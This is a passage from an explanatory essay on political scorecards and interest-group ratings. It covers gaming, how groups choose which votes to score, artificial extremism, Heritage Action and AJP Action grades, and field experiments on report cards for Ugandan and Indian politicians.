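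The reply is strongest when the document makes a specific promise that outsiders can check. A promise to publish test results within 30 days is easy to enforce, but a promise to "take safety seriously" is almost too vague to break. Raters have some control over this because they decide what wording earns points.

Gaming can also burden other people. Luff cited an estimate that each written question cost £129 to answer, which would put the 140 extra questions a day in 2005–06 at about £18,000 a day. Harper objected that most of that cost was overheads the government would have paid anyway. Luff cared more about the delays, because an MP with an urgent question had to wait behind questions asked for show.

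### Checking an outcome the rater does not score

Telling gaming from improvement requires checking an outcome that the rater wants to improve but does not score. For the invented company, this could be its factory injury rate, taken from insurance or government records. If its grade rises from 0 to 50 while its injury rate changes about as much as that of similar unrated companies, the points probably came from paperwork.

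Thaddeus used a related method, checking scored indicators against records that US News did not use. This can expose a false figure, but it would not have caught the law schools' temporary jobs, because those graduates really were employed. To catch those, someone would have to look at what graduates earned a few years later, or how many were working as lawyers.

It is harder to find a suitable outcome to measure for MPs. More questions could mean closer scrutiny of the government, but someone would have to judge whether the answers revealed anything new. mySociety decided that disclaimers were no substitute for good measures because users did not really read them. The site had already tried to make the point by jokingly counting how often each MP used three-word alliterative phrases such as "she sells seashells". It removed the whole section in July 2020.

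An outcome is a useful check partly because nobody is trying to improve it for the sake of a grade. If the rater adds injury rates to the formula, the company has a reason to classify injuries as minor or discourage workers from reporting them. A rater can reduce this risk by taking the figures from a source the company does not control, such as hospital records, or by keeping one outcome out of the formula and using it to audit the rest.

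## The view that a grade matters only when someone acts on it

Gaming a scorecard takes time or money, so a rated party will do it only if a better grade is worth having. Some people think it usually isn't, because a grade has no effect until someone who controls votes, money or endorsements uses it to help or hurt the rated party.

People who hold this view can accept that legislators dislike bad grades. But they doubt that embarrassment over a low score often outweighs the anger of a donor or party leader, since most votes please some people and annoy others.

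### When a threat is big enough to sway a vote

Suppose an advocacy group sends a key-vote alert, and a legislator would rather vote the other way. On this view the legislator will follow the group only if

chance that someone uses the bad score against them × loss if that happens > cost of voting the group's way

A legislator who defies the group might lose a primary. Voting the group's way can bring complaints from constituents, trouble with party leaders and the discomfort of going against one's own judgement. In an invented example, losing the seat counts as a harm of 100 and voting the group's way as a harm of 4. If a bad score brings a 5% chance of losing the seat, the expected loss is 5, and the legislator follows the group. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 1, and the legislator ignores the alert. The break-even chance is 4%.

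A small risk can therefore be enough to sway an official whose career is at stake. The group can raise the risk by recruiting members in the district or finding a challenger. Improving the scorecard helps only if voters or donors then use it more.

The chance in the formula is the extra risk from one more bad vote, which depends on where the legislator already stands. Suppose a group scores 20 votes a year and funds a challenger against anyone who finishes below 80%. A legislator who has voted against the group once can do so three more times without danger, since 16 out of 20 is still 80%. One who has voted against it four times risks a challenge by doing so again. A legislator far below 80% can ignore the group for the rest of the year, because another bad vote adds no risk.

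A group that makes an effective threat may rarely have to carry it out. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, modeled interest groups that can threaten to fund a candidate's opponent. In the model, groups win support partly with money they never spend, which may help explain why real groups spend so little on campaigns compared with what government policy is worth to them. A group that legislators fear may therefore have punished as few of them as a group they ignore.

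### Scores as campaign tools

Some of the groups that popularized percentage scores meant to use them to reward and punish legislators. *More Than a Score* (Charnock, 2018) draws on the archives of two such groups. Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) was a liberal group founded in 1947, and Americans for Constitutional Action (ACA) was a conservative group founded in response in 1958.

Unions had already tried something similar. In March 1938 Labor's Non-Partisan League, a union campaign organization, published a table of congressional votes, and in July it gave an A to members it supported and a D to members it opposed. The grades matched the table poorly, as some members with an A had sided with the league on only six of twelve votes and some with a D on seven. A single vote on a wages and hours bill mattered most, and the league also considered who was vulnerable. It was using the grades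 to announce whom it would help or attack. Only three of its roughly 40 House targets lost.

In the 1940s liberal groups and unions mostly printed tables of individual votes, which readers had to add up themselves. By 1957 ADA was publicizing a percentage it called the "liberal quotient". ACA published an index in 1960, based on 77 Senate votes and 40 House votes from the previous few years. Percentages suited newspapers, and in 1967 a Dallas headline reported that ACA had rated two Texas Republicans 100 and a Democratic senator 0.

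ADA and ACA used the scores to decide whom to help. ACA gave priority to incumbents with high ratings who faced strong opponents. In 1964 it spent $109,000 of its $188,000 in receipts on direct campaign help. It typically spent about $1,500 on a House candidate and $2,500 on a Senate candidate. For 1966 it planned to support 43 candidates in primaries and actively oppose 65. Its executive director told the trustees that the purpose of its interim ratings was "to harass our opponents and compliment our boys".

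Politicians with high scores did not get the same help in both parties. Charnock found that ADA favored liberal Democrats over liberal Republicans, and that ACA came to prefer conservative Republicans to conservative Democrats. In the 1964 elections ACA helped 200 Republicans and 17 Democrats. Both parties then had liberal and conservative wings, and ACA's chairman, Ben Moreell, hoped the parties would eventually realign as one conservative party and one liberal party.

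Political scientists later used ADA and ACA scores to measure how far apart the parties had moved. Charnock argues that the groups designed the scores to drive the parties apart, so the scores were never a neutral measure of that separation. The scores also depended on which votes the groups chose. In 1942 ADA's predecessor counted ten foreign-policy votes out of 20, and Georgia's House delegation, all Democrats, averaged 75%. In 1944 it counted three out of 18, and the same Georgians averaged 46%. Much of the fall probably came from the extra domestic votes, on which southern Democrats were more conservative.

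There is strong evidence that the groups intended to polarize Congress, because their leaders wrote it down, but much weaker evidence that they succeeded. Charnock says the records are too patchy to quantify their contribution. ACA calculated that 74% of its candidates won in 1960 and 56% in 1964, but incumbents usually win, and 1964 was a Democratic landslide. In the Niskanen Center's *Counterproductive Interest Group Polarization*, the political scientist Jesse Crosson said that most interest groups sat near the middle in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. ADA and ACA were exceptions, and they may have been early followers of a change that had other causes.

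Legislators' letters to ACA show the harm that following a group could do. In 1960 Wint Smith, a Kansas congressman, complained about farm policy, writing that "you expect us to break every small person, business and bank in our area". A modest campaign contribution was unlikely to make up for that harm.

A high score could also hurt a congressman. An advertising script from the 1964 campaign, kept in ADA's files, urged voters to defeat any congressman on the group's "Honor Roll". In a conservative district, a high scorer's opponents were the people most likely to act on an ADA score.

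### Heritage Action's key votes

Heritage Action's scorecard is a well-known recent example of one that legislators feared and then largely stopped fearing. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, set up the group in 2010 as its campaigning arm, according to Ballotpedia's *Heritage Action for America*. The Washington news site NOTUS reported in 2024, based on interviews with members of Congress, staff and former Heritage officials, that the group's alerts had once swayed conservative votes.

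Heritage Action updated its grades in real time, so activists could call a member's office soon after a vote. It graded final votes on bills and also votes on the rules for debating them, which party leaders normally expect their own side to support. A former leadership staffer recalled that leaders were furious because the grades exposed how little control they had.

A few members also faced a primary challenger. Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, lost his 2014 primary to Dave Brat, who cited Cantor's 52% lifetime score as one reason for running. Voters may have had other reasons to reject Cantor, so his loss does not show that the score decided the election. But if other Republicans thought the score had played a part, the chance in the formula rose for all of them.

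By 2023 a Heritage alert could fail even on a major bill. Townhall's *Heritage Action Puts Lawmakers on Notice Over Debt Deal* (2023) covered the group's warning against a bill to raise the federal debt limit, and most House Republicans voted for the bill that day. A year later a former senior official told NOTUS that "the teeth are not there in the way that they used to be", because members Donald Trump liked no longer had to worry about low scores. Representative Mike Kelly's score had dropped from 96% to 49% between sessions. Kelly, whom Trump called "a great congressman", said he did not follow the scores.

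The formula suggests why Trump's approval displaced the grade. Suppose again that Heritage's threat is worth 5 and that the loss from voting its way is 4. If Trump opposes the group, and defying him brings a 20% chance of losing a seat worth 100, the loss from voting with Heritage rises from 4 to 24. If Trump agrees with the group, the risk of defying him is already enough to decide the vote. The grade makes no difference in either case, though it can still matter on votes that Trump does not care about.

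Since Trump's return to office, Heritage Action has mostly asked for votes that he wants too. In its *Key Votes* alerts for summer 2025, the group urged a "yes" on his tax bill and on his cuts to foreign aid and public broadcasting. Heritage Action (2026) announced a scorecard with twelve key votes and eight bills for members to cosponsor, and called it "the ultimate litmus test". A Republican who votes as the group asks may just be following the president.

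The 2026 primaries showed that Trump could punish members of Congress. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky congressman, had a perfect 2024 score from the Club for Growth, a group that campaigns for low taxes and spending, and Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana had 62%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress grew more conservative in 2024 in annual Club for Growth scorecard*. Both men lost to Trump-backed challengers, according to the Associated Press' *Ed Gallrein defeats US Rep. Thomas Massie in Kentucky GOP House primary* (2026). Massie had opposed the president's tax bill and the war in Iran. Trump was not the only one acting against him, since Trump-aligned groups spent more than $7 million on the race and pro-Israel groups another $9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump-backed Ed Gallrein defeats Thomas Massie in Kentucky* (2026).

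Four months before the primary, Massie had earned the top score in the Republican Liberty Caucus' *RLC Publishes 2026 Liberty Index* (2026). The caucus, a small-government group, stated in its *Liberty Index 2026* (2026) that a high score was not an endorsement.

Massie's defeat shows that sanctions affect careers, but he knew the risk and voted against Trump anyway. The formula can account for this if we assume that he strongly disliked voting against his principles. But nobody can directly observe how strong that dislike was, and a theory that can explain any vote by adjusting it is hard to refute.

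### Grades that only record party loyalty

A more sceptical form of the view is that many grades measure the legislator's party, which is already settled. The National Taxpayers Union's *NTU Rates Congress* (2026) gave House Republicans an average of 86% for 2025 and House Democrats 9%. Selective scoring cannot explain this gap, because the group counts every vote that affects taxes, spending, debt or major regulation. *The Trump Scorecard* (Koronowski 2025), written for a liberal advocacy group, found that 89% of Republicans in Congress had voted with the president every time. A scorecard does not change the vote of a legislator who would have voted with the party anyway.

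A change in a grade can also reflect the president's agenda, as with Senate Republicans' LCV scores in 2017. In the Club for Growth Foundation's *2025 Congressional Scorecard* (2026), Elise Stefanik of New York scored 89%, compared with 54% over her lifetime, and Chris Smith of New Jersey scored 84%, compared with 45%. The Club counted several votes on the president's own bills that year, so these Republicans were probably supporting their president rather than moving toward the Club's views. Some Democrats also scored above their lifetime figures, so the choice of votes probably explains part of the rise.

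Massie's score went the other way, falling from 100% to 73%, the second lowest among House Republicans. Meanwhile, his rating from the Communications Workers of America rose. The union's scorecard page, *Rep. Thomas Massie*, lists 80% for 2025 and 15% for his career, while the average House Republican got 1%. Nothing suggests that the union had threatened him or offered him anything. He was breaking with his party, including on some votes the union counted.

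This argument is weaker when scores differ within a party. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that three Republican senators had perfect scores from Heritage Action in 2026 while Susan Collins of Maine had 23%. That information could help a primary voter or donor, even if it had no effect on how Collins voted.

### The reply from reputation

People who stress reputation can point out that legislators often care about grades even when they face no apparent sanction. In 1960 August Johansen, a Michigan Republican, wrote to ACA that he did not know where he had lost 3% but would console himself with his zero from ADA. Heritage Action told NOTUS that congressional staff still contact it to ask which votes it will score, and some are frustrated when their boss has missed one. In April 2026 the Office of Rep. Clay Higgins (2026) issued a press release about his 100% rating.

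Much of this evidence fits either view. Higgins presumably advertised the rating because some voters in his Louisiana district like it, in which case it affects him through their votes. Senator Josh Hawley, who had a perfect Heritage score in 2024, told NOTUS that he was proud of it but had never changed a vote because of a score. He would probably have said this even if a score had changed his vote, since few politicians admit to taking instructions from a lobby group.

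The formula can also include reputation, as a loss that does not depend on anyone else acting. If the embarrassment of a bad grade always counts as 1, the legislator in the first example needs only a 3% chance of losing the seat, instead of 4%, to follow the group. With no threat to the seat, the grade would change only votes where following the group means losing less than 1 in other ways. The two sides then disagree mainly about how big the embarrassment is. The Israeli officials Kelley describes kept complaining about a Tier 2 grade that carried no sanctions, which suggests that the embarrassment can be large for a government. A legislator whose own supporters dislike the rater may feel none, or may even be proud of a score of zero.

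To decide between the two views, we need a case where the grade changes but the sanction does not, or the reverse. Kelly is roughly an example of the first, since his score fell from 96% to 49% but he kept Trump's support and stayed in the House. His indifference fits the view that only sanctions matter, but he is one member, and the embarrassment of a low grade may have influenced others.

Heritage Action's decline is roughly the reverse case, since the group kept publishing grades after its threats had weakened, and members said they paid less attention. But its standing may have weakened too. Trump distanced himself from Heritage in the 2024 campaign over Project 2025, Heritage's plan for a new administration (Lewistown Sentinel, 2026). Republicans' goals may also have changed. Ryan Walker, Heritage Action's executive vice president, denied to NOTUS that the group's influence had waned.

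Comparing many legislators is more reliable than interpreting one group's history. Researchers have done this with statistical studies of scored votes, and with report cards in Uganda, where some politicians held competitive seats and others held safe ones. Legislators who have announced their retirement would be another useful group, because they still receive grades but no longer fear a primary. If they kept voting with a group on the votes it scored but not on similar unscored votes, fear of losing their seats could not be the reason.

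## Do legislators vote differently when a vote is scored?

Members of Congress know that a group will score some of their votes and that many others probably won't be scored, so researchers can compare how members vote in the two cases. The most relevant study is Roberts and Bell's *Scoring the Senate* (2008), which examined how parties, electoral considerations and interest groups affected roll-call votes, in which each member's vote is recorded. Senate party leaders generally got the results they wanted, but some senators were willing to break with their party when particular groups had announced that they would score the vote.

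Both findings can be true, because a group can change votes without changing whether a bill passes. Suppose the majority party has 55 of the 100 senators, and a key-vote alert persuades three of them to defect. The bill still passes by 52 to 48. Leaders with votes to spare may also let a few senators defect, in which case the alert only affects which senators do so.

Party pressure is hard to separate from the effect of an alert. Suppose senators vote with their party 95% of the time on unscored votes and 90% of the time on scored ones. To credit the group with the 5-point difference, a researcher has to know that party leaders pressed equally hard on both kinds of vote and that voters at home cared equally about both. A farm-state senator who breaks with the party on a scored farm bill may be responding to farmers rather than to the scorecard. Statistical models can account for a senator's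 party and state, but not for a private promise or a phone call from the majority leader.

Few studies since then have looked directly at key-vote alerts, and some recent work measures groups' money instead. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) covers 666 House roll calls from 2005 to 2018. The more money representatives had received from groups opposing their constituents' preferred position, the more likely they were to vote against that position. The effect was larger when natural disasters and similar news distracted attention from politics. Because the timing of disasters does not depend on the House calendar, this is good evidence that interest groups matter. The result may not carry over to scorecards, though, because contributions may work best when voters are not paying attention, and groups publish grades partly to get voters' attention.

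### How groups pick the votes

Groups choose which votes to score rather than sampling them at random. *Pick Your Poison* (Kisaalita 2020), a political science dissertation, looked at the ratings of the American Conservative Union (ACU), a different group from Americans for Constitutional Action. In 2017, the ACU scored 25 of the House's more than 700 roll calls. Only four of the 25 were on measures that became part of a law, and almost half were on amendments that failed in the House. The ACU says it picks votes that show differences between members, which are not always the most important votes.

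Groups choose which votes to score, so a simple comparison of scored and unscored votes is misleading. Suppose that ten Republicans defect on the average scored vote and four on the average unscored one. The group may have persuaded the extra six, or it may have picked votes that were going to split the party anyway. Kisaalita's study of House ratings by the ACU and the liberal ADA from 1980 to 2017 makes the second explanation credible. She found that both groups chose votes that created artificial divisions within the party they preferred. Scored votes would therefore show more dissent even if scorecards had no effect on how members voted.

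Selection can also hide a real effect, because groups care most about close votes on major bills, where party leaders also press their members hardest. Suppose 20 members would defect on an ordinary vote but only eight on one where leaders press hard. If an alert raises the eight to 14, it has changed six votes, yet the scored vote still has fewer defectors than the ordinary one.

Scorecards may have their largest effects where there is no roll call to study. If an alert leaves the leaders without a majority for a bill, they can drop it before the vote. Congress also passes many measures by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Kisaalita cites research that found that voice votes are common even on landmark laws, and that members' willingness to go on record varies with electoral and institutional pressure. A member who fears a bad grade may prefer that nobody ask for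 a recorded vote.

Some groups tell legislators well in advance what they will score. Common Cause (2024), which campaigns for democratic reform, wrote to House members in April 2024 listing the votes and bills that would count in its scorecard that summer. It promised several reminders, which would include the deadline for cosponsoring the bills. This notice gives the scorecard time to influence members, but every office gets the same letter, so there are no unwarned members to compare them with.

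The cosponsorship deadline could still provide some evidence, because Congress records the date each member signs on to a bill. If signatures clustered in the weeks between Common Cause's letter and its deadline, as trafficking laws did before the State Department's yearly report, members were probably responding to the scorecard. But signing on to a bill is much easier than casting a difficult vote, and some of those members might have signed later in the year anyway.

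Groups that score a single subject offer another test. If a scorecard pulled members away from their usual positions on that subject, their votes on it should put them in a different order from their votes on everything else. Kisaalita tried this with the National Education Association, the large teachers' union, over four Congresses from 2007 to the start of 2015. The union's ratings put members in much the same liberal-to-conservative order as their whole voting record did. This was partly because the union scored some votes that were not strictly about education, but the votes that were gave a similar order. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because the order would also stay the same if the union moved every Democrat by the same amount.

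### Artificial extremism

The choice of votes also distorts the grades. Groups tend to score close votes, which often divide members at about the same point on the political spectrum. In 1992 the political scientist James Snyder showed that scoring such votes makes many moderates look more extreme than they are, an effect known as artificial extremism.

Six invented legislators sit on a line from 0, the most liberal, to 100, the most conservative. A conservative group scores five votes. Each vote divides the chamber at a point on the line, and legislators to the right of that point side with the group. In one version, all five votes divide the chamber at 50. In the other, they divide it at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

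| Legislator's position | Score if all five votes divide at 50 | Score if the votes divide at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0% | 20% |
| 45 | 0% | 40% |
| 55 | 100% | 60% |
| 75 | 100% | 80% |
| 95 | 100% | 100% |

The legislators at 45 and 55 nearly agree, but in the first version one scores 0% and the other 100%, because the group has in effect asked them the same question five times.

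In 2017, Democratic senators Joe Manchin, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly sided with Republicans on three of the four votes that put Neil Gorsuch on the Supreme Court. According to Kisaalita, the American Conservative Union (ACU) scored only the fourth, a change to the Senate's rules on which every senator voted with their party. For the year, the ACU gave Heitkamp and Donnelly 0% and Manchin 8%, and listed all three in its "Coalition of the Radical Left". The lowest-scoring Republican, Susan Collins, had 48%.

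Political scientists often use DW-NOMINATE, which places members of Congress on a scale from −1 to 1 using nearly all of their recorded votes. Manchin and Collins were only 0.053 apart on it, less than 3% of the scale, but 40 points out of 100 apart in the ACU's ratings. Heitkamp and Donnelly were the second and third most conservative Democrats in the Senate.

If a scorecard places members differently from their full voting record, the small number of scored votes is probably not the reason. Kisaalita drew hundreds of random samples of 25 and 100 roll calls and found that they placed members consistently with the full record. So 25 votes can be enough to place members if they are chosen at random.

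Keith Krehbiel, another political scientist, calculated in a 1994 reply to Snyder that the bias was small. The two were contributing to a debate over whether congressional committees attract members with unusual views, such as supporters of farmers on a farm committee. Researchers had tested this by comparing committee members' ratings with those of the whole chamber. Artificial extremism could hide a real difference, since the legislators at 55 and 95 in the example both score 100%. Krehbiel agreed that the ratings were biased in this way on average, but calculated that the bias would seldom lead researchers to the wrong conclusion.

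Krehbiel's reply should reassure anyone comparing large groups of members on the same votes, but it is less useful to a voter looking up one moderate senator or a researcher looking for changes in behavior. In the first version of the example, a legislator who moves from 45 to 55 has a score that rises from 0% to 100%, while one who moves from 55 to 95 shows no change. A scorecard built on close votes will therefore exaggerate some changes in behavior and miss others.

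Researchers have tried to correct the scores. *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings* (Herron, 2000) presents a method for bringing ratings closer to legislators' real preferences. The method worked better than unadjusted ratings on simulated data, and Herron then applied it to old ADA ratings. When advocacy groups announce that the grades they give have risen, they usually cite the unadjusted figures.

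### From four A's to thirty

In May 2026 Americans for Justice in Palestine Action (AJP Action), which lobbies Congress and endorses candidates, published grades for members' records on Palestine. Thirty House members got an A, up from four in 2024. AJP Action's *2026 Congressional Scorecards are out!* (2026) presents the rise as a sign of how much "public pressure and organizing" had moved the issue. It does not single out the scorecard as the cause, but readers could easily take the increase as evidence that grading members works.

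The group had changed nearly everything about the grades in between, as a comparison of AJP Action's *Palestine Congressional Scorecard* (2024) with AJP Action's *Palestine Congressional Scorecard* (2026) shows:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House members graded | 213, all Democrats | 433, from both parties |
| Period covered | From October 7, 2023 | Two Congresses, from 2023 |
| Formula | Weighted percentage | Points added and subtracted |
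| Needed for an A in the House | 88% | 20 points out of a possible 35 (13 out of 19 for new members) |
| House members with an A | 4 | 30 |
| House Democrats with an F | 195 (92%) | 36 (17%) |

Grading more members explains almost none of the rise in A grades. No Republican got an A, and Maxine Dexter of Oregon was the only new member of this Congress who did. Cori Bush, one of the four members with an A in 2024, had lost her primary. At least 26 members who were already in Congress therefore had an A in 2026 but not in 2024.

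The share of House Democrats with an F fell from 92% in 2024 to 17% in 2026, and a change in conduct alone is unlikely to explain that. The new formula probably explains much more of the drop. In 2024 a House member needed 69% for a C, and anything under 59% was an F. In 2026 a returning member could get a C with any total from −2 to 11, so one who did nothing on Palestine would score 0 and get a C. Cosponsoring bills made up only 5% of a House member's grade in 2024. In 2026 each cosponsorship was worth three points, more than a vote, and a member who cosponsored the three pro-Palestinian measures listed for the House had nine of the 20 points needed for an A.

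The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019), the largest American business lobby, also changed its formula. It used to base its scores entirely on votes, but it cut votes to 80% of the score and gave 10% to cosponsoring bills it supports (and not cosponsoring those it opposes) and 10% to cosponsoring bills from the other party. A member with 90% on votes, 50% on the first cosponsorship measure and 20% on the second would drop from 90 to 79 (72 + 5 + 2) without doing anything differently. The Chamber warned that many scores would change.

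Scores from different years would not be comparable even if the formula stayed the same, because the votes are different. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder wrote in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers* that the scales behind such scores can "shift and stretch", and they built an index to correct for this. An easier set of votes shifts everyone's score up, and a more divisive set stretches the gaps between members. Any such correction has to rely on members who served in both periods, and it will work poorly if all of them changed their views at once, since that looks much the same as an easier set of votes.

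The politics of the scored items had also changed. In June 2024, a Democrat who wanted a good grade often had to oppose a Democratic administration. The 2026 scorecard gave points for signing letters that opposed Donald Trump's statements about removing Gaza's population and asked about the arrest of Mohsen Mahdawi, a Palestinian student activist. Most Democrats would find those letters easier to sign.

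Even so, some of the rise is probably real. Two of the nine House members with an A or B in 2024, Bush and Jamaal Bowman, lost their primaries that year, so their colleagues had reason to fear a high grade from AJP Action. More than two dozen members still reached an A, which changes in the formula alone probably don't explain. The war in Gaza had also gone on for two more years, and AJP Action says that public opinion shifted dramatically.

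The group published its data for both years, so someone could measure the change properly by applying one formula to both. A simpler check would use a bill that came up twice. AJP Action counted both the 2023 and 2025 versions of the Antisemitism Awareness Act as anti-Palestinian. Comparing the cosponsors of each version would show whether members had changed their minds about nearly the same text, regardless of how many points the group gave them.

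Neither check would show that the scorecard caused the change. That would require a comparison with similar members whom AJP Action did not grade, but it had graded every House Democrat. It left out Republicans in 2024 because it found little or no support for Palestinians among them, so they are a poor guide to what ungraded Democrats would have done. The Senate grades are even less useful because the reports give inconsistent accounts of them. The main findings of the 2024 report list no senator above a D, but its conclusion says four got a B, and the 2026 report names five senators who had a B in 2024.

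### Alerts at random

A group could settle much of this by choosing at random which votes to score. Suppose it lists 60 upcoming House votes it cares about and sorts them into 30 pairs, matched by subject, expected closeness and how hard party leaders are likely to press. For each pair, it flips a coin, sends a key-vote alert for one vote and promises not to score the other. Pressure from leaders, other groups' alerts and public interest would then tend to be similar across the two sets of votes. If members sided with the group on the votes with alerts more often than chance would explain, the alerts would be the likely reason.

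The group has to promise not to score the other vote, because members who suspect that the group will count it at the end of the year may vote as though they had received an alert. The experiment would then understate the effect of scoring.

The experiment would also need many votes. All 435 members see the same alert, so each vote counts as roughly one observation. Suppose the share of the majority party siding with the group typically varies by 15 percentage points from one vote to the next. With 30 votes in each set, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 15 × √(2/30), or 3.9 points, so the alerts would have to move members by nearly 8 points for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. In a party of 220 House members, that is about 17 people, probably more than most groups can move. Close matching would help, as would having ten groups run the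 same experiment together.

The hardest part of such an experiment may be finding a willing group, since few would agree to ignore half of the votes that matter most to them. A group could score its few top priorities and choose at random which of the others to score, but the results would apply only to those lesser votes. An alert might have more effect on them because party leaders care less about the outcome, or less effect because members doubt that anyone would fund a primary challenger over an obscure amendment.

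## Do politicians work harder when voters will see a report card?

Researchers have run such experiments on politicians outside Congress. In Uganda, India and Vietnam, they randomly chose whose records to publicize, and in the United States, they randomly chose which state legislators to warn about fact-checkers. The Ugandan report cards graded diligence, such as attending meetings, and the Indian ones covered spending on the poor. LCV's scorecard is somewhat different because it counts how often a member took the group's side.

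### Ugandan members of Parliament

Starting in 2007, the Africa Leadership Institute, a Kampala NGO, graded all of Uganda's elected MPs each year. In *Policing Politicians* (2012), Humphreys and Weinstein reported on a field experiment they ran with the institute during the 2006–2011 parliament.

The institute's researchers read transcripts and attendance books, taped committee meetings and visited constituencies to check whether MPs kept offices there. They then graded MPs on their work in the full chamber, in committee and in the constituency. On average, MPs attended 23 of 87 sittings, but three never came and 40 never spoke. MPs' ratings of one another matched the chamber grades fairly well (a correlation of 0.41), so the grades probably measured something real.

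The national press covered every MP's grades, so the lottery determined only whose voters would also hear about them from the institute. In December 2007 the institute picked 147 MPs, about half of those eligible. It had first grouped the eligible MPs by party and ordered them by their earlier scores, so that the two halves would be alike. It wrote to every MP to tell them the result and printed the list of chosen MPs in each later scorecard. In the chosen constituencies it planned four-hour workshops where staff would explain the MP's grades and the MP could reply. The chosen MPs therefore knew more than three years before the 2011 election that their voters would hear about their record.

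They did no better than the other MPs. At the last measurement they ranked 4.7 percentile points lower for work in the chamber, 2.3 lower for committee work and 1.1 higher for constituency work, and chance could explain each difference. The range of uncertainty for chamber work runs from about 11 points worse to 2 points better, so a worthwhile improvement there is unlikely. For constituency work it runs from about 6 points worse to 8 points better, so the workshops may have produced a modest gain.

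The workshops did not change the relationship between an MP's scores and the chance of re-election either. Humphreys and Weinstein also compared MPs just above the cutoff for a letter grade with MPs just below it. MPs who narrowly got the better grade were in general no more likely to win, even though anyone in Uganda could have heard about the grades on the radio.

Humphreys and Weinstein had predicted that MPs would game the scorecard by neglecting work that helps constituents in order to earn points. They checked seven measures of local services. Access to piped or borehole water was about 8 percentage points lower in workshop areas, and residents' overall opinion of services was slightly worse. But the chosen MPs had not raised their scores, so gaming seems an unlikely explanation. If the seven measures are independent, there is also a roughly 30% chance that at least one will look significant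 by luck.

The explanations for the lack of effect were proposed after the results were known. In areas without workshops, 10.6% of people said they knew of the scorecard, compared with 14% in areas with them. When interviewers returned to some areas and described the scorecard, the figures were 45% and 65%. Yet people in workshop areas guessed their MP's score less accurately. MPs or their representatives attended about three-quarters of the workshops, and a low chamber grade was associated with a hostile mood only at workshops where neither was present. Some MPs told local officials not to cooperate or sent the police to stop a workshop, and the institute held only 89 of the 108 workshops it had planned for constituency MPs.

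Humphreys and Weinstein concluded that MPs had been able to neutralize the information, and that a few better-informed voters would rarely have changed the result when the median winning margin was 19 points. This is plausible, but MPs chose which workshops to attend, so the evidence about the mood at the workshops is weaker than the evidence from the lottery.

The result is evidence against the idea that the prospect of facing voters with a bad grade is enough to change how politicians behave. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reputation in general, because newspapers had already embarrassed MPs in both groups. Attendance rose by about the same amount in both groups after the first scorecard, but Humphreys and Weinstein judged the increase small and short-lived.

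### Ugandan district councilors

A similar trial with local politicians had a more encouraging result. Grossman and Michelitch (2018), in *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections*, worked with ACODE, a Ugandan organization that scores district councilors from 0 to 100 on their legal duties, including attending council, meeting constituents and checking on schools and clinics. The trial covered 408 politicians in 20 districts, and the average score at the start was 46.

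ACODE presented all the politicians' scores each year to officials and party representatives at district headquarters. For a randomly chosen half of the politicians, it also took the scores to voters, in 354 community meetings in 2013 and 339 in 2014. About 40 people came to each. ACODE explained what councilors are supposed to do, showed how the local councilors compared with others in the district, and handed out posters and calendars with the scores. It invited the councilors, so they knew what their voters had heard.

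Across all the councilors, the meetings made almost no difference. Grossman and Michelitch combined the scores with ratings by fellow politicians and civil servants and the results of a practical test. On this combined measure, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely politicians normally differ), which is indistinguishable from zero.

The effect was 0.17 among councilors in competitive seats, defined as those won in 2011 by less than the median margin of 22 percentage points. It was also 0.17 on the scorecard alone, or roughly three points out of 100. The estimate for safer seats was slightly negative. If competition made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence that competition matters is decent but not overwhelming.

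The best evidence that councilors were not merely collecting points comes from a task that ACODE did not score. The researchers offered primary schools grants of about $100, and councilors had two weeks to get schools' applications signed and delivered. In competitive seats, councilors whose scores had gone to voters completed 2.1 applications on average, compared with 1.37 for the others. The difference is about 50%, though it falls a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

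Surprise inspections of schools and clinics found no improvement in services. Grossman and Michelitch attribute this to a single councilor having little control over whether a clinic has medicine. They also report that councilors in competitive seats started more development projects without getting more money in total, probably to please voters in more places. Having more but smaller projects may not be an improvement. Grossman and Michelitch write that there was no such effect on average, but they estimate 0.24 for all councilors and 0.27 for those in competitive seats, so competition explains this result less clearly than the others.

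Grossman and Michelitch proposed two reasons councilors might respond: fear of losing the next election, which should matter most in competitive seats, and fear of losing respect in the community, which should matter most where a councilor's constituents belong mainly to one ethnic group. They found support only for the first. The results therefore favor the view that grades work only when backed by sanctions, although ethnic makeup is a crude measure of how much a councilor minds embarrassment. Competitive seats were also not randomly assigned. Politicians in them had lower scores to begin with and were less likely to belong to the ruling party, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

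### What happened to the councilors at the next election

The same councilors faced voters in February 2016. Grossman, Michelitch and Prato (2020), in *The Effect of Sustained Transparency on Electoral Accountability*, estimated that the meetings raised the chance of re-election by over six percentage points for councilors with above-median scores and cut it by over nine points for those below. Purohit's summary, *Regular and sustained information on incumbent performance improves electoral accountability*, puts the gain at 2 to 5 points and the loss at 7. The direction is the same in both, but the size is evidently uncertain. Grossman and colleagues had publicly filed their analysis plan in advance, but they acknowledged that 396 constituencies were too few for much precision.

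Much of the effect came before anyone voted. According to Purohit, the meetings made low scorers 7.7 percentage points less likely to run again and parties 10.6 points less likely to renominate them. Where the incumbent's party was strong, a low scorer also faced about one more challenger.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Councilors worked harder where seats were competitive, but bad scores drew challengers mainly in party strongholds. Perhaps councilors in strongholds underestimated how much the scores would hurt them, or councilors in competitive seats improved enough to put challengers off. The published version, Michelitch, Grossman and Prato (2024), lists its departures from the original plan.

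### Two years' notice in Delhi

City councilors in Delhi have funds to spend on local works. They spent 54% of these funds on roads and 16% on sanitation, although only 2% of surveyed residents complained about roads and nearly 70% named sewage and drainage as a concern (Banerjee, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2019, *Public Information is an Incentive for Politicians*, early draft).

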